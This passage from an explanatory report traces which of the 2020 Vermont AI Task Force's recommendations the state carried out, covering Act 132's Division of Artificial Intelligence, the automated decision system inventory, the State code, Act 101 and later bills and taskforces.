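Choosing what to teach is a harder problem for retraining. Programming, the obvious choice in 2020, now looks risky for somebody starting out. Fleming and colleagues found that employers were paying more for design and for knowledge of a particular industry. In business and finance jobs, the value of industry knowledge rose by an average of $6,387 a year between 2010 and 2017. A bookkeeper who has worked with dairy farms for 20 years already has much of that knowledge, so a short course on using AI in farm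 accounts might serve her better than starting again as a junior programmer.

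## Which recommendations did Vermont carry out?

Vermont acted mainly on the proposals that concerned its own government. Doing so took two attempts and more than two years, and the legislature created a much weaker body than the Commission the Task Force had wanted.

### The bills of 2020

On February 11, 2020, about four weeks after the final report, the House gave a first reading to two bills based on it. One of them, H.920, was meant to carry out the report's economic incentives. Two days later the House moved the bill to the Committee on Commerce and Economic Development, where it died, according to LegiScan's *VT H0920* (2020).

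Cina introduced H.921 to create the Commission and adopt a code of ethics, but this bill also failed to pass. It was a short-form bill, which in Vermont has a title and a statement of purpose but no legal text, so a committee would have had to write the law. The bill's statement of purpose, in the Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Commission and code of ethics* (2020), describes a code "to guide the Commission", while the Task Force had written its Code for everyone who develops or uses AI in Vermont. The difference may just be loose wording in a one-page bill.

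Cina also presented the report's proposals to the House Appropriations Committee that year, but there is no sign that they received any funding. The pandemic emptied the State House in mid-March and probably ended any chance these efforts had of succeeding.

### How a Commission became a Division

Cina tried again in 2021 with H.410 and three co-sponsors. The House Committee on Energy and Technology heard from several people who knew the Task Force's work well. The Vermont Legislature's *An act relating to the use and oversight of artificial intelligence* (2022) page lists former members Dooley and Donna Rizzo, Combs for the Agency of Digital Services, and Seguino, who was testifying again. It also lists an executive from the marketing company Faraday.

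The committee merged H.410 with another bill, H.263, and the House passed the result unanimously. The bill it sent to the Senate lacked the proposed Commission's two most ambitious features, its coverage of private business and its independence. In a statement published in the Vermont Public Interest Research Group's *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, Cina described a Commission that would study only the AI that Vermont's government developed, used or bought. According to *Legislative Report 1/22/2022*, a newsletter by committee member Yantachka (2022), the Commission would be under the Agency of Digital Services.

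The Senate Committee on Government Operations took up H.410 on April 6, 2022, and held a second hearing on April 14. By the morning of April 20, a committee draft had replaced the Commission with a Division.

The legislature's page on the bill gives no reason for the change, but the best guess is money. *Side-by-Side Comparison* (Wasserman, 2022), the legislative lawyer's summary of the two versions, shows that the House bill had a section on a staff position and an appropriation for the Commission. The Senate kept the position but told the agency to pay for it from existing resources. Agency officials also testified at the first Senate hearing and may have preferred a division that answered to them, though that is speculation.

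The governor approved H.410 as Act 132 on May 24, 2022. It took effect on July 1 and differs from the Task Force's proposal as follows:

| | Proposed Commission | Act 132 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent body | Division within the Agency of Digital Services, whose secretary appoints the director; a separate Advisory Council gives advice |
| Scope | All AI development and use in Vermont | AI that state government develops, uses or buys |
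| Ethics code | Monitor and revise the proposed Code | Propose a State code and update it every year |
| Powers over business | None, but could recommend laws | None, and recommends laws only on state government's AI |
| Reporting | Annual | Annual, by January 15 |
| Duration | Permanent | No end date for the Division; the Advisory Council expires |

The Division started with one position, which the Senate draft had the state convert from a vacant post elsewhere in the executive branch. The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Council noted in its January 2025 report that the agency had since done the work by using part of other employees' time.

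Because the Division belongs to the agency that runs the state's computers, its director is much more likely than the proposed Commission to find out what software the state uses. In this respect Act 132 resembles a different recommendation in the final report, that the Agency of Digital Services promote and assess AI across state government. It also shares that recommendation's flaw of having one office both encourage and judge AI.

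The report clearly influenced this law. The findings in the Vermont Legislature's Senate draft recount the Task Force's work and state the intent to implement "some of the specific recommendations". *Vermont Bill Could Create a Permanent AI Commission* (Maruri, 2022) also traced the idea to the Task Force while the bill was still in the House.

### The definition becomes law

Act 132's definition of AI systems is further evidence. The definition, which still stands in the *Division of Artificial Intelligence* chapter of the Vermont statutes, follows the final report almost word for word. It includes the Task Force's own addition about imitating intelligent behavior, so the legislature must have taken it from the Task Force and not directly from the European Union. The main omission is the remark that AI systems are usually software.

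The definition is broad enough to cover a thermostat, but this has done little harm so far. The definition determines which systems the Division reviews, and the Division can ignore thermostats. Companies have no obligations just because their products meet the definition.

### The inventory

Act 132 also requires the Agency of Digital Services to keep an inventory of automated decision systems in state government. The Task Force had not proposed this. The idea probably came from H.263, the bill that the House committee merged with H.410.

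The agency has to record what each system does, who sold it, what data it uses, what it costs, and whether an independent third party has tested it for bias. It also has to distinguish systems that make final decisions from those that only inform human decisions. The Task Force lacked this basic information in 2020.

The agency's first report under this law, *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (Nailor, 2022), listed 11 systems on December 1, 2022. Most were office and network tools. The road-sign software and a program that detects changes in land cover from aerial photographs came from the University of Vermont. Four of the 11 made final decisions, including one that decides when an employee must confirm a login with a second step. None decided who gets a public benefit or whom the police should watch.

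No third party had tested any of the 11 systems for bias, though this hardly matters for software that grades pavement. But the agency also left most of the inventory's cost column blank and gave no savings for any system, so a legislator could not have used it to judge whether the state's AI was worth the money.

Nailor asked the legislature to narrow the inventory to "artificial intelligence systems", because the legal term "automated decision system" also covers spreadsheets and other low-risk tools. The complaint is fair, but spreadsheets can do harm. If a formula wrongly cuts a family's heating aid, the family loses the same amount whether or not the formula is AI. The Vermont Legislature has kept the broad term in the statute section *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory*.

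Nailor pointed out that a system can pass a bias test and still produce biased results because of how an office uses it, so the agency proposed recording whether anyone monitors the outcomes. It also suggested ways to fix a system without switching it off. For example, if a program gives odd results for families with more than four children, the office could send those cases to an employee. The example was hypothetical, as the inventory contained no such program.

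Concourse's *Vermont IT Status Report & Strategic Plan* (2026), a third-party profile, gives the latest count of the inventory, 37 systems in February 2026. That is more than three times the first count, though some of the increase could come from better record-keeping or from counting different things. Kelley (2026), in *ADS 2026 Annual Report*, a slide presentation by the agency, includes a page of additional AI systems, such as autonomous public transit and automated grading. The page seems to list possible uses rather than systems Vermont was running.

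In 2026 Vermont legislators introduced a bill, *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services*, to make the inventory more useful. Under the bill, the agency would check each system for weak security and risks to personal data. It could also ask an office to stop using a hazardous system, but could not order it to.

### The State code

The State code of 2023 is Vermont's closest equivalent to the proposed Code. *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (Canada, 2025), a presentation to Vermont legislators, outlines its three parts: how the state uses AI, what characteristics the systems should have, and what outcomes they should produce. The State code covers only state government, so it is narrower than the proposed Code but much easier to apply. Vermont has never adopted the proposed Code for private business.

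The State code also distinguishes systems with a direct impact from those with an indirect impact. This distinction is sensible because a state cannot examine a spam filter as closely as a program that turns down benefit claims. But the inventory, which uses the same labels, shows that they are hard to apply. In 2022 the agency labeled the road-sign software "direct" but described its impact as "none". It labeled a security program "indirect", although the program could disable an employee's computer. *What Does Vermont's Public AI Inventory Reveal?*, by a business group called the Vermont Technology Alliance, examines a published version of the inventory. In that version, only security tools and login checks were listed as having a direct impact on citizens. If stricter duties depend on the label, the state needs to apply it more consistently.

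Another part of Act 132 addresses some of the issues the proposed Code raised. The Senate draft required the Division to recommend, by January 2024, how the state should tell people that an automated system had affected them, explain the decision in plain words, and let them contest it. The legislature asked only for recommendations, which would not help a claimant wrongly flagged by software until the state turned them into policy or law.

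### What the Division has done

Combs, who had served on the Task Force, became co-chair of the Advisory Council. In May 2025 he and Josiah Raiche, the state's chief data and AI officer, reported to a House committee on the Division's work. *Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview* (Combs and Raiche, 2025) lists dozens of pilot projects, more than 300 trained state employees, help with flood response, and ChatVT, a chatbot for state staff. These items describe activity but don't show whether any of it saved time or improved a decision.

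Raiche, at least, was frank about the chatbot's limits. In a demonstration for VTDigger's *Meet ChatVT, the state of Vermont's homemade AI chatbot* (2025), he had it write a recipe for eggs Benedict in the style of a federal regulation, and he called the polished result useless. An office that promotes a tool can evidently also criticize it, though a funny recipe is easier to criticize than a system the state has spent years on.

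Act 132 left open whether the Division should also cover AI outside state government and required an answer by January 2025. The Advisory Council recommended a modest expansion, in which it and the Division would collect and share good practice for businesses. It warned that a larger public role would probably need funding, permanent staff, and rulemaking power. In their slides, Combs and Raiche went further and asked legislators to consider oversight of the private sector. Five years after the final report, the state's AI officials had returned to the scope the Task Force first proposed.

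The legislature enlarged the Advisory Council instead. Act 132 had given it ten seats, and two acts of 2026 raised the number to 16. The new seats went to:

- a member with experience in health care, whom the Vermont Medical Society appoints;
- a member with experience in public education, whom the teachers' union appoints;
- the state's director of professional regulation;
- the head of the Board of Medical Practice;
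- the State Treasurer;
- a member with relevant expertise, whom the governor appoints.

At a February hearing recorded by Golden Dome VT (2026), a service that transcribes legislative sessions, Miles Latham, the state's director of AI, had supported a broader membership. The Advisory Council had also asked for members who knew about copyright, digital privacy and small business, but it got no seat reserved for any of these. It had wanted to continue indefinitely, in two-year terms that renewed automatically unless the legislature ended them. The legislature instead moved the Council's expiry date from June 30, 2027, to June 30, 2030.

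### Rules for private business

In 2026 Vermont also began to regulate some private uses of AI. Act 101 (H.814) recognizes "neurological rights" and requires disclosure when AI is used in health and human services. According to the legal summary site Ungovr, the disclosure requirement covers chatbots that stand in for mental health professionals and AI that helps decide insurance coverage. The disclosure rules took effect on July 1, 2026. Vermont has also enacted a law on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of candidates.

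Both laws regulate particular uses, as Cohn had recommended in 2020, and the legislature passed them without waiting for an independent commission. This doesn't show that the report led to either law. Cina does connect the report to Act 101, since he helped present H.814 to a Senate committee. But by 2026 many people were using chatbots for health advice, and a legislature could easily have reached the same rule without reading a report from before ChatGPT. H.814 had also started as a much bigger bill, as the legislative lawyer Jen Harvey told senators in a hearing that Golden Dome VT transcribed.

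Broader proposals have had less success. In February 2025 nine representatives introduced H.340 (Vermont Legislature, *Vermont House Bill H0340*, 2025) to regulate companies that develop or use automated systems for consequential decisions about consumers. The bill was meant to prevent discrimination, one of the dangers the Task Force had listed. Cina and 12 co-sponsors later introduced H.821, which the House sent to its commerce committee in January 2026. Neither bill had led to a general law on private AI when Ungovr compiled its summary.

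Federal policy has made such laws riskier. In May 2025, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, seven leaders of two Vermont House committees wrote a joint letter on the subject (James, Campbell and colleagues, 2025). Congress dropped the moratorium that July. In December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A House committee heard in a January 2026 briefing, recorded by Golden Dome VT, that the possible grounds include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules.

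The administration wants a single national policy that interferes with the technology as little as possible. A reasonable argument for this is that a small company may struggle to follow 50 different sets of rules. But the findings of Vermont's Act 132 had already credited the Task Force with concluding that states have a role "especially where national and international action is not occurring". By that reasoning, a strong federal law would weaken the case for state rules, but a federal ban on state rules would not if it put nothing in their place.

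Act 132 is probably safe because it concerns software the state uses in its own offices. Act 101 is more exposed because it applies to private insurers and chatbots.

### The economy, schools and retraining

After H.920 failed, little came of the Task Force's business proposals. There is no sign that the report led the state to set up low-cost computing for AI firms, small grants to towns, or hackathons.

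On May 18, 2026, Governor Phil Scott issued an executive order creating an AI Economic Taskforce, chaired by Neale Lunderville, the head of Vermont Gas. The taskforce has three working groups, according to the governor's announcement in Vermont Business Magazine, *Governor Scott establishes Vermont AI Economic Taskforce*. One is to assess the state's readiness for AI by the end of the year, another is to write a toolkit for small employers, and the third is to prepare a guide for towns and a map of AI's effects on them.

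The announcement mentions the Advisory Council but not the 2020 report, and the new body has a different purpose. The Task Force mostly wanted to help firms that made AI, while Lunderville wants ordinary firms to use existing AI products. He told Weinstein (2026) that a small manufacturer might cut the time for drafting proposals from 20 hours to five. This is probably the better plan for a state with few AI companies.

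The governor gave the new taskforce 90 days, or until August 16, to name up to five ways AI could help state employees serve the public. On August 7 the University of Vermont announced in *UVM's Kirk Dombrowski Named to Vermont's AI Taskforce* that its vice president for research would lead the working group on economic growth, and that the group was still preparing its recommendations.

Vermont has done even less in schools. There is no sign that the legislature required them to teach AI or paid to prepare teachers for it. In January 2025 the Advisory Council was still planning to ask whether there were opportunities for AI education "and if so, at what levels", although the Task Force had already recommended teaching pupils about AI. The law does require the Advisory Council to educate the public about AI, which carries out a small part of the report. The council's new seat for public education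 may help, and so may a study that legislators were considering in March 2026. The version of H.814 that Golden Dome VT recorded that month would have required the council to report on responsible uses of AI in education, health care and human services.

The report does not appear to have led to a retraining program for adults either. The Task Force had wanted courses for adults in any job that was changing, but the 300 people the Division trained were state employees learning to use AI in their existing jobs.
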